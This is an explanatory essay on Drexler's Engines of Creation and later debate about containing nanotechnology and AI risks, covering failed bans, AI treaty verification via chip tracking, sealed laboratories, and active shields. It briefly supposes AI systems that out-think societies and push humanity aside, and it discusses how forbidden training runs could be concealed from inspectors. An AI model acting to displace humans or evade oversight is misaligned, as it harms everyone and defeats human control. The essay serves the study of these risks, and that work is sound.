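# Strategies for surviving dangerous technology in Drexler's Engines of Creation

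## Why did Drexler think dangerous technology could not be stopped?

*Engines of Creation: The Coming Era of Nanotechnology*, a 1986 book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, introduced general readers to nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant building things molecule by molecule under precise control. Much of the book is hopeful, describing cheap goods, repaired cells, and settlements in space. Chapter 11 ("Engines of Destruction") and Chapter 12 ("Strategies and Survival") discuss how the same technology, together with advanced artificial intelligence, could kill or enslave everyone, and what people might do about it beforehand.

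Drexler was writing during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had deterred each other with nuclear weapons for decades, and the Reagan administration wanted to add a missile defence partly based in space. When Drexler asked who would build the new machines first, he was thinking of cooperating democracies on one side and the Soviet bloc on the other. Much of his reasoning about what could and could not be stopped depends on there being such a rival.

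### The machines

The central device is the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that builds objects by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control. It is roughly like the ribosome in living cells, which follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins. Drexler argued that assemblers would handle a far wider range of materials and could build more assemblers. He called anything that makes copies of itself a replicator, though here the word usually means a machine built by assemblers. If one machine copied itself every thousand seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours.

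Drexler called whichever organisation or group of governments develops assemblers first the "leading force". Given the military stakes, he assumed that some government or alliance would effectively control this force.

No one has built an assembler, and prominent chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, have argued that the kind of machine Drexler described could not work. Drexler's defenders reply that it would not break any law of physics. No experiment has settled the dispute.

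### What he was afraid of

The best-known danger in Chapter 11 is an accident. Genetic evolution has limited life to a system based on DNA, RNA and ribosomes, and Drexler expected assemblers to do everything that system can do and more. He compared them to early transistor computers, which beat the most advanced vacuum-tube machines because they had better components. In the same way, artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and cover the Earth in inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field already called this the gray goo problem. Drexler saw a parallel threat from AI systems that work together as people do, which could out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, push humanity aside.

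Drexler thought careful engineers could avoid an accident. He considered theft and abuse "a different and greater problem", because engineers would then face intelligent opponents. A state with assemblers could copy existing weapons in vast numbers and with better materials, or release programmable "germs". Its engineers could prepare the designs years ahead, since atoms are standard parts with well-understood behaviour, so the state might go from its first assembler to a decisive arsenal almost immediately. A replicator able to destroy all life would require "only a single speck made of ordinary elements", whereas nuclear weapons require masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes.

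In Chapter 11, Drexler warned about what governments might do to their own people. "Even the most ruthless police have no use for nuclear weapons," he wrote, but they would have plenty of use for miniature surveillance devices, for AI that listens to every conversation without half the population having to work as listeners, and for molecular machines that tranquillise or lobotomise. A state might also stop needing people. Rulers have needed workers because human labour was the foundation of power, but with assemblers to make things and AI to replace engineers, administrators and even leaders, a state could prosper while discarding anyone it liked. Drexler thought the outcome would depend on whether the state exists to serve its people or the people to serve the state. Totalitarian governments had killed their citizens by the millions even while they depended on human labour, and he expected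 that they might eliminate people wholesale once they did not. He therefore demanded that no oppressive state take the lead in developing the technology.

### Four ways of stopping, and why he rejected them

The natural response to dangers this large is to stop the research. In Chapter 12, Drexler examines ways to do so, from individual to worldwide efforts.

Personal restraint gets short treatment. A researcher can refuse to do the work, but in a diverse world others will carry it on.

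Drexler thought local suppression, meaning laws against certain research in a city, a country or an alliance, would do harm. A popular movement can win such laws only where the people hold power, so even its greatest possible success would take the democracies out of the race and leave a more repressive state in the lead. He compared this with unilateral nuclear disarmament. Nuclear weapons can smash armies and spread terror, but they cannot occupy territory or rule a population, so a country that gave them up could still resist an invader. Resistance would fail against a state with assemblers and advanced AI, which could seize and rule, or exterminate, even "a nation of Gandhis". He added that campaigns for suppression would use up activists' energy and turn worried researchers into enemies. He thought people would be drawn to the idea anyway because stopping a local polluter does reduce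 local pollution, and a local ban on a global danger looks like the same kind of success.

Drexler called a verified worldwide ban "more promising", but argued that it would be harder to achieve than nuclear arms control for two reasons. First, there is no clear place to stop. Nuclear technology depends on certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets it apart from other activities, so negotiators can define it and in principle ban it. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as computing does to AI, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits that somebody will want. Second, a ban would be harder to verify. Reactors and weapons systems are large, and inspectors can at least limit the size of a secret force. Dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible, so nobody could be sure that a laboratory somewhere, or in the long run "some hacker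 in a basement", was not close to a breakthrough.

The remaining way to stop the technology worldwide was force. Because inspection would fail, military pressure would not be enough, and one power would have to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals. Even if it succeeded, the rest of the world would have to trust a major technological power that had shown its willingness to use its strength to suppress its own research and keep watch everywhere, for ever. Drexler expected the watch to lapse eventually. Threats would then emerge in secret, in a world where the ban had also prevented open work on defences. In Chapter 11 he had written that only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could hold back independent development indefinitely, and that such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the threat it was meant to prevent.

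Drexler held that a partial ban is worse than none, because it restrains only the people who obey it and gives the lead to those who don't. This argument is more convincing if the technology arrives quickly. With swift replicators or advanced AI, he thought, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". If that is right, a country cannot ban research, watch what happens and change its mind. If the technology arrives more gradually, a country that stops for two years loses some ground but can start again, so local suppression looks like a damaging mistake but not a fatal one.

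Drexler still saw a role for opponents of the technology, because "we will need selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold threats back until defences are ready. He thought activists should guide the advance instead of trying to halt it. Later writers turned this idea into the principle of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

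### Relinquishment, and force as a last resort

The best-known case for stopping dangerous technology anyway came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) reported rereading *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years and finding some of its safeguards naive. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

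Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them, without preconditions, and the conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. The American reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create the first time but are easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy, so a country that invents them adds to its own danger. Drexler assumed that rivals would reach the breakthrough whatever the leader did, but Joy's precedent suggests that the leader's own research may be what puts the weapon within their reach. Which of them is right depends on how much harder a technology is to discover than to copy, and that surely varies.

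The United States gave up biological weapons and was not conquered, which counts against the idea that partial suppression must end in disaster. But it still had nuclear weapons to deter attack. And the Soviet Union, much as Drexler would have predicted, signed the 1972 convention and then ran a secret biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of employees, into the early 1990s.

Joy accepted Drexler's two objections to a ban almost in full, though he seems not to have noticed. He granted that the new technologies do not divide cleanly into commercial and military uses, and that they need neither large facilities nor rare materials. He still called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and said that it gets harder as forbidden activities become harder to tell from legitimate ones. He proposed inspection on an unprecedented scale, new protections for trade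 secrets so that companies could tolerate it, and a code of ethics, like the Hippocratic oath, under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it. Whistleblowers might well expose a big programme, but the oath again relies on personal restraint, and it fails if a few capable people decline to take it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

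The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the same facts as Drexler but was more willing to use force. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) dealt with dangers that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Because nobody could learn from a first mistake with such dangers, he concluded that governments must act early and accept the sacrifices involved. He agreed that a destructive replicator looks considerably easier to build than a defence against one. He therefore thought a period of vulnerability would probably follow, during which the technology must be kept out of the wrong hands. Regulating it would be hard because it needs no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories. Respect for national sovereignty, he wrote, is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against such a risk. Until countermeasures existed, states should stay ready to use pre-emptive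 force, as a last resort, against anyone who insisted on going ahead if agreement proved impossible.

Pre-emption that ends once a defence works differs somewhat from the policy Drexler rejected, which was conquest to suppress research permanently. It does not require eternal vigilance, and the stronger side can work on the defence in the meantime. Drexler came close to this idea in Chapter 11, where he expected that a leading force unsure of the outcome of an arms race would use its strength to keep opponents from catching up. But two of his objections still apply. The target may have nuclear weapons, and the attacker has to know where the laboratory is. If replicators are as easy to hide as both men believed, pre-emption works only against the projects that someone happens to find.

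### Does the inspection problem hold for AI?

The argument so far depends on the claim that inspectors would have nothing to look for. That was a reasonable guess about AI in 1986, and it is still true of the finished software, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. But Drexler's argument left out how much machinery it would take to produce the file. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can manufacture. To some extent, these chips give inspectors something to look for, as rare isotopes did for nuclear weapons.

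Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) agree with Drexler that a country achieves little by stopping alone, and they base the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on this point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades, until somebody knows how to make it safe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their treaty therefore starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would press all other countries to join.

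The treaty prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several existing models already exceed. Developers would need approval and would be monitored for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and would need no permission below 10²². To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. H100s are Nvidia data-centre chips, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips, because rogue data centres would be hard to detect.

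These thresholds partly address Drexler's complaint that no line marks where to stop. A treaty can use an arbitrary line, such as 10²⁴ operations, as long as each side can measure how close the other is to it. Inspectors with access to the chips could, at least in principle, estimate how much training the chips have done.

Unfortunately, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that it is unclear whether anybody could monitor them. The danger Drexler saw in a hacker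 working in a basement would then have been delayed by some years but not prevented.

Their remedy is to outlaw the research that produces better algorithms, which gives inspectors much less to look for. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an investigation of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that amount unmonitored.

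That figure probably makes things look worse than they are. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a cluster big enough to notice. Perhaps tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to watch. Most people and companies also obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the number speculative. However, AI systems are taking over more of the research, and copies of a program are much harder to find than scientists.

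Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' computers and short-notice inspections. Drexler wrote that verifying such an agreement would take "constant, intimate inspection of each side's laboratories by the other's experts", and the list gives a rough idea of what that would involve. Governments have been reluctant to accept anything so intrusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, but no member has ever done so.

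The objection that inspection would not work seems wrong about large training runs but mostly right about research. A verified halt could delay the technology, plausibly by years, but would become harder to maintain the longer research continued in secret. This weakens Drexler's argument, since he thought ordinary verification would not work at all.

Other objections concern motive more than detection. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that a slowdown would be desirable if laboratories in several countries could verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, replied that the company had understated the barriers, above all by never mentioning China, which he thinks has taken an interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. He also quoted Anthropic's admission that training runs are "far easier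 to conceal than missile silos". Training runs can be easy to hide even if chips are easy to track, because a forbidden run inside a known data centre may look from outside like ordinary business. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have physical access to the chips as well as a record of where they are.

Whether anyone would cheat depends on what they expect to win. Drexler treated the breakthrough as a prize that whoever came first could use against everyone else. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, including its makers, and if governments came to believe that, they would have far less reason to defect. Many of the people who matter do not believe it at present. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but two months later he described a halt as "both infeasible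 and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Drexler made the same case against local suppression forty years earlier. Lifland (2026) quoted Amodei's remark in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but argued that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore concluded that the United States should pause at once, try very hard to negotiate a deal, and resume only if China seems determined to race.

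The US and China have so far made only a little progress towards a deal. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Days later President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, found that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements both countries could accept will need further research and testing.

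## How could researchers work on replicators without releasing one?

If nobody could stop the research, researchers would need a way to do it safely. Drexler, like Bostrom later, expected a dangerous interval between the first assemblers and the first working defences, because engineers would need assemblers to build those defences. Chapter 11 sets out tactics for containing replicators during that interval, assuming the leading force means well.

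### Replicators that cannot live outside

The obvious tactic is to isolate replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Drexler thought this "no great challenge", because a simple replicator has no intelligence and nobody would have designed it to escape.

Drexler preferred machines that would be harmless even if they got out. Engineers could give each one a counter, like those in cells, that stops it after a fixed number of copies. They could also make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" or on bizarre conditions that exist only in the laboratory. A machine designed from scratch need not have even the elementary survival skills that evolution has given living cells.

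A copying error could delete the counter, so Drexler also wanted replicators that cannot evolve. Each would carry several copies of its instructions, compare them to correct mistakes, and shut down long before damage was likely to cause a lasting change. An uncorrected error would probably just break the machine, as random changes break most computer programs. Organisms can often survive small changes, partly because their ancestors were good at evolving.

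In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle recommended combining vitamins with a further safeguard, the "broadcast architecture". In this design, the machine carries no blueprint and receives its instructions by transmission, so it stops copying itself if the signal stops.

Biologists had already tried something similar. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the rules for recombinant DNA research (moving genes between organisms) combined physical containment (precautions against escape) with biological containment (using organisms that could not survive outside). In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds recommended the same combination for replicators. He judged the DNA rules a success, since the feared epidemics of cancer-bearing bacteria never came, but noted that the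 authorities relaxed the rules as experience showed the fears to be overblown. If the organisms were never very dangerous, their good record is weak evidence that the containment would have held dangerous ones.

### How much safety can redundancy buy?

Counters, walls and sensors can all fail. Drexler proposed redundancy, which he illustrated with a bridge that needs five cables to stay up. Each cable breaks about once a year, at an unpredictable time, and a repair crew replaces it within a day. With only five cables, the bridge would last about ten weeks on average.

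With six cables, it falls only if two break on the same day. There are 15 possible pairs, and the chance that both cables in a given pair break on a given day is 1 in 365². With ten cables, six must break on the same day, and there are 210 possible groups of six. The expected lifetimes are therefore roughly:

- six cables: 365² ÷ 15 ≈ 8,900 days, or about 24 years
- ten cables: 365⁶ ÷ 210 ≈ 11 trillion days, or about 31 billion years

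The book gives about ten years and over ten million years, and its web edition notes that a reader found a problem with the maths. Ten years is close if a broken cable always stays down for a full 24 hours, which gives about 12 years. Ten million is much too low on either reading. Drexler's point still holds, because the mistake understates the benefit of redundancy. Four extra cables multiply the life of the bridge by more than a billion.

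This works only if the cables break independently. Suppose that an earthquake snaps all of them once in a thousand years, on average. The ten-cable bridge then has an expected life of just under a thousand years, and so would a bridge with a hundred cables. Drexler was aware of the problem, and wrote that engineers who want reliable transport between two islands should build two well-separated bridges of different designs, then add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports. For software, he cited work at UCLA in which several programmers worked separately on the same problem and their programs voted on the answer. That helps, but programmers working separately can still make the same mistake on a hard case.

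Theft is harder to guard against than an earthquake because a thief looks for a single way to defeat every safeguard. Once the thief has worked out how to open one lock, a hundred identical locks provide little more protection than one.

### Limited assemblers for the public

Drexler proposed giving the public limited assemblers, which would leave people with less reason to steal. These assemblers would make only preset products and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. People could have as many houses, cars, computers and toothbrushes as they wanted. The machines would not make nuclear weapons or dangerous replicators unless someone had programmed them to, and reprogramming them would take special tools that only assemblers could build.

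Drexler hoped this would also weaken other groups' motive to develop assemblers independently, and ease the moral pressure to release unrestricted ones immediately. That seems plausible for people who want cheap goods, but it does nothing to satisfy a government that wants weapons, and such a government might eventually have the tools to do the reprogramming.

The leading force would still need unrestricted assemblers to make the limited ones. A serious thief would target the unrestricted ones, and Chapter 11 has little on how to guard them beyond isolation. Reynolds thought that licensing only dependable professionals to handle the riskiest machines would be incomplete protection, since determined offenders get around the controls on explosives through theft, bribery and blackmail.

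### Sealed laboratories for research

Scientists and engineers would need freely programmable assemblers too, for experiments. For them Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory, an object the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The user steers a simulated assembler arm on the screen, while inside the device a real arm makes the same movements with real molecules. The working part is a sphere built in layers. From the outside in, they are:

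1. Sensors, which fire a demolition charge if anyone tries to remove or puncture them.
2. A thick shell of diamond composite, prestressed to hold in the pressure when the charge burns.
3. Thermal insulation.
4. The demolition charge, a shell the size of a peppercorn made of tiny blocks of metal and oxidiser, laced with electrical igniters.
5. A smaller composite shell.
6. More sensors, which can also fire the charge.
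7. The workspace, no wider than a human hair but with room for millions of assemblers.

The charge would burn in a fraction of a second and produce gas almost as hot as the surface of the Sun, enough to melt any possible substance. Each sensor layer would consist of many sublayers, so that one could make up for flaws in another. A replicator might escape by eating its way along the wires that carry power and signals through the shells, so Drexler's notes suggest making the wires from the most conductive material available. Any replacement segment would then raise the electrical resistance and reveal the replicator.

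Inside such a sealed laboratory, Drexler wrote, people could build even voracious replicators "in complete safety" and test possible defences against threats. A useful invention would go through a public safety review, giving people time to think before they programmed limited assemblers to make it for everyone.

Drexler imagined children and hobbyists owning these laboratories, so the seals would have to be very reliable. If there were a billion laboratories and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of leaking in a year, one would leak every year on average. More sensors could lower that rate, but a flaw in the shared design would affect all billion at once.

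*Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a later version of the scheme. A researcher in Texas remotely runs experiments in a Maine laboratory that has the security and secrecy of a Swiss bank and must answer to regulators for ensuring that only information leaves. This improves on the earlier version because nobody can take the device home and attack it at leisure.

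### A design can leave even if the machine cannot

A sealed laboratory is designed to let information out, which is also its main weakness. A user can build and test a destructive replicator inside, then destroy it and keep the design. The world is then safe only as long as nobody outside has an unrestricted assembler that can build the replicator.

As a last containment tactic to keep things that way, Drexler proposed that the leading force "burn the bridge" from ordinary technology to assemblers by destroying or locking away the records of how it made the first ones. He expected the first crude assemblers to come from specially designed protein machines that would quickly become obsolete, so losing the protein designs would not slow later progress. No one would have to forget anything, because each team would know only a small part of the process, just as people reached the Moon without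 any one person fully knowing how.

In the book's notes, Drexler conceded that this would be a stopgap at best, because the methods used to design the first assembler would be harder to hide than the design itself. He added that people might use sealed laboratories to develop "machines that can themselves be made without assemblers" and that can in turn make assemblers. A rival with no assembler could therefore use a sealed laboratory supplied by the leading force to work out another way to build one, using ordinary chemistry, then take the instructions out and follow them elsewhere.

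That gap is too serious to leave to the back of the book. The public review would not close it, because the review covers products for limited assemblers, not what users see on their own screens. The operators in Maine could in principle check every design before it left, but under the 1991 scheme they also keep their customers' work confidential.

Biology already offers a partial example. Reynolds pointed out in 2003 that scientists could synthesise viruses in ordinary laboratories with off-the-shelf technology. Once such equipment is common, locking a virus in a freezer does not really contain it if its genetic sequence is public.

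Secrecy has its own difficulties, because a capable person can still produce secret information after the government locks up its records. Reynolds retold the story of a scientist from the wartime atomic bomb project who wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 because he wanted an approved safe for his weapons calculations. He had left the programme five years earlier but had been doing the calculations in his own laboratory. He had no security clearance and could not get one, so it was illegal for him to have the information he had just worked out.

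### From accidents to abuse

Drexler had called abuse the greater problem in 1986, but readers mostly remembered the gray goo. In his 1990 afterword he wrote that abuse was the enormous problem and that the book had presented the danger of accidents misleadingly, because there is little incentive to build a replicator that even resembles one able to survive in nature. He gave the example of a car, which needs petrol, oil and brake fluid. No accident could enable it to forage in the wild and refuel from tree sap.

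By 2004 Drexler had dropped the self-copying machine from his plans for manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced "Safe exponential manufacturing", his paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They proposed desktop factories where tiny fixed machines make small parts and join them into larger ones. Such factories could still multiply productive capacity quickly, but a machine removed from one would be as inert as an unscrewed light bulb. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, had already argued for a self-contained, centrally controlled factory, much like a larger limited assembler.

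Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. This ban is much narrower than the ones Drexler rejected in Chapter 12, and legitimate manufacturers would lose nothing by obeying it. They considered weapons a more pressing concern because weapons are easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment. A safe factory does not do much to prevent this danger, since it could make weapons as readily as anything else unless someone restricts what it makes.

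Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, supported a targeted ban but warned that although replicators are unnecessary, it does not follow "that nobody will build them". He quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what gray goo would need in one small package: mobility, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints, the ability to digest random chemicals, and the ability to build. A factory machine has only the last of these. Combining all five would take substantial engineering, but the Center worried that irresponsible hobbyists might release modified versions of a working design, as they do with computer viruses.

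The Foresight Institute tried to turn the containment tactics into professional rules. A 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, produced the first draft, and in a later discussion of it Bill Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 of the *Foresight Guidelines* (2000) stated that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. It recommended vitamins, broadcast instructions, expiry dates and audit trails, and discouraged mutation outside sealed laboratories. It also called for encrypting each machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it, which would prevent evolution. Version 4 (2004) followed the new thinking and asked manufacturers to use no self-replicating machines at all. It also asked developers to score their own compliance from 0 to 5.

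The lawyer Martine Rothblatt objected that nearly half the guidelines dealt with self-replication, which their authors considered unnecessary and therefore unlikely. Lewis (2009) agreed that this distracted from more important problems, and added that the Asilomar rules had governed an existing technology, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away. Both criticisms seem fair. Rules that developers apply to themselves are best at preventing accidents, and by then Drexler and his colleagues were mainly worried about people who would ignore the rules.

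Jacobstein (2006), who edited the guidelines, wrote in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that stopping one might take an active monitoring and immune system. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit had likewise assumed that someone would eventually escape regulation and build new weapons. They hoped that containment would first allow several decades of peaceful development in which to prepare protection, or a few years if smart machines helped.

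## Could defences be ready before the weapons?

Drexler saw containment as a way to gain time. He expected that some independent group would eventually build a dangerous replicator, and that people would then need a defence able to fight it. In *Engines of Creation* he called this an active shield.

### Walls and white blood cells

Drexler wanted nanomachines that would work rather like white blood cells, recognising and destroying dangerous replicators of any kind. He thought it was brittle to rely on walls or distance for protection, because "no fixed wall will be proof against large-scale, organized malice" and a single replicator that got through could bring disaster.

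In Chapter 12 Drexler extended the term "active shield" to any automated system that protects without threatening, and the book's glossary defines it as having built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use in attack. Such a system would be hard to design, because it has to defeat anything an intelligent opponent could build, yet its owners must be unable to use it against their neighbours.

Drexler nevertheless thought a shield was essential because secrecy and limited assemblers would only delay independent development. He wrote that no one had suggested a plausible alternative. In Nanotechnology Now (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow called the idea "seemingly suicidal" but was troubled that he could not at first think of a better one.

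### The attacker has the easier job

The main difficulty, as Drexler admitted, is timing. He wrote that dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than the systems that stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". An immune system is more complex because it has to cope with every bacterium it meets, while a bacterium needs only one way of living. Engineers could start designing shields before they had assemblers to build them, but he did not think even a vigorous effort would remove the period of danger.

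Drexler proposed developing the shield through competition, much as the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO had evolved successful fleets for a naval war game. Engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would pit attacking and defending machines against one another inside sealed laboratories of various sizes. The only limits would be the starting conditions, the laws of nature and the laboratory walls. Over many small battles, the players would learn the minimum a defence needs to win reliably. Promising shields would then undergo larger tests in Earthlike environments in space.

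Attacking your own defences is a good way to find their weaknesses, and software companies pay people to do it. But every round of this contest would also improve the weapons. Sealed laboratories let information out, so by the time a shield could win reliably, many hobbyists might have designs for replicators that had beaten all the earlier shields. Limiting the contest to a few trusted teams would reduce that risk, but Drexler was counting on a large and varied group of participants.

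### Why Drexler expected shields to work

Drexler granted that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. He argued that people could still know a defence was possible, because similar ones already exist and defenders have survived a billion years of conflict. Cells use enzymes against viruses, bodies use white blood cells against bacteria, and societies use police against criminals and armies against invaders.

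They have survived as populations, however. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but it would still count as a successful defence by this measure because Europeans survived. A natural germ that kills all its hosts also dies out, whereas a designed replicator might not need hosts. In his notes to Chapter 11, Drexler also says that hydrogen bombs could vaporise any of these defenders, and he thought the prospect of retaliation had kept anyone from trying. Such deterrence does nothing about an accident or an attacker who is willing to die.

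He also argued that defenders have the advantage of fighting at home, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. Similarly, an immune system that recognises a germ can draw on the whole body. These advantages are a reason to think that a finished shield could hold, but they have little bearing on whether anyone could finish it in time.

Drexler expected the leading force to keep its rivals from catching up, so he thought attackers would have only what they could gather in secret within the protected territory. The threat to the shield would then be more like crime than war.

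The shield therefore depends on dominance over rivals, and this argument fails if the leading force cannot or will not hold everyone else back. The need for secrecy also limits replicators less than armies, because a few hidden machines can multiply by consuming whatever is around them.

Drexler argued that if automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, the leading force could do a million years of design work in one year. He thought this might be enough to build a reliable shield against "all physically possible threats". At that rate, a rival one day behind would be more than 2,700 years of design work behind, which helps explain why he thought such a lag could be fatal.

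But even a million years' worth of design work would need testing, and some tests are slow. Tiny machines work quickly, so a battle between them in a sealed laboratory might be over in seconds. A shield for the whole Earth has to operate among forests, oceans and people without harming them, and checking that it does so over ten years takes about ten years. Simulations could shorten the wait only if engineers already understood ecosystems well enough to trust the results. Drexler's plan for tests in space suggests that he did not expect to rely on design alone.

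### How much warning would there be?

Whether a defence could react in time depends partly on how fast replicators can spread. Freitas (2000) made a first attempt to quantify this in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* ("ecophagy" means eating the biosphere). He estimated that the simplest replicator able to live on all kinds of organic matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least about 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If food were always within reach, the descendants of one such machine could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

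In practice, replicators released at a single point would need about a month to spread around the world on the wind. An attacker could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites.

Heat is a more useful limit. Replicators would give off heat as they broke and made chemical bonds, and Freitas assumed about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of new replicator. Replicators that consumed the biosphere in hours would release enough heat to burn the material they were feeding on. Freitas thought climate monitoring would immediately detect warming of roughly 4°C, and replicators working slowly enough to stay near that level would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. The warning would also come early, since in one of his examples heat starts to slow the replicators when they weigh only 0.001 per cent as much as all living things.

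The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had calculated that extremely efficient machines might in theory need only a thousandth of that energy, which on Freitas's figures would cut the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and he expected a machine able to digest everything to be complicated and wasteful. His expectation seems reasonable for early replicators, but a permanent shield would also have to deal with later ones, which might be more efficient.

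Some replicators would give much less warning. Freitas considered "gray dust", airborne solar-powered machines that build copies of themselves almost entirely from the gases in the air. Instruments could detect them when they blocked about 1 per cent of sunlight, and about three and a half hours later they would block nearly all of it. The machines would then shade one another and multiply more slowly, taking another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

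He proposed that a million sites, about one per town, each launch 88 kilograms of defensive robots, which would spread a mesh over the whole planet and let it sink through the air. One sweep would take about 24 hours, so even if the robots launched at the moment of detection, the sky would be dark for most of a day before the sweep finished. Ten thousand times as much mesh could cut the sweep to about 15 minutes. Either way, somebody would have to build and position the robots beforehand.

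Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. Freitas thought the best strategy for an attacker would be to let replicators multiply quietly, then have them all stop copying and start destroying. While the replicators were multiplying, defenders would have three advantages: they could build large stocks of machines in advance, those machines would not have to copy themselves and fight at the same time, and wrecking a complex machine takes less effort than making one. Once the destruction began, only the first advantage would remain fully effective.

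He therefore wanted defenders to find replicators early, and estimated how much surveillance that might take. Checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would require roughly 10²¹ microscopic monitors. Together they would occupy 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1 per cent of the power humanity was generating. These quantities are surprisingly small, but people would have to accept machines inside every living thing, including themselves.

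### What if the shield attacks?

Joy thought the shield would be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He also doubted that anyone could build shields soon enough. Freitas's calculations did not reassure him. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying later in 2000 that a shield against ecophagy appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

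"Nothing" is too strong, because Freitas preferred defensive robots that cannot copy themselves, so a faulty batch could do damage but not multiply. Joy's objection becomes more convincing as the surveillance becomes more thorough. Machines that routinely enter every cell have the access a weapon would need, so an intruder who learned to control them would not have to build a weapon.

False alarms could also be a problem. Freitas's monitors would examine about 10¹⁹ cells every second. If they wrongly raised the alarm only once in a trillion checks, they would still produce ten million false alarms a second, and he wanted each detection to trigger a prompt response. He recommended research into how defensive machines could distinguish friendly machines from hostile ones. He also recommended an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, and infrared satellites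 to look for unexplained hot spots. The satellites and the moratorium carry little of the risk that worried Joy, but on their own they would not stop a determined attacker.

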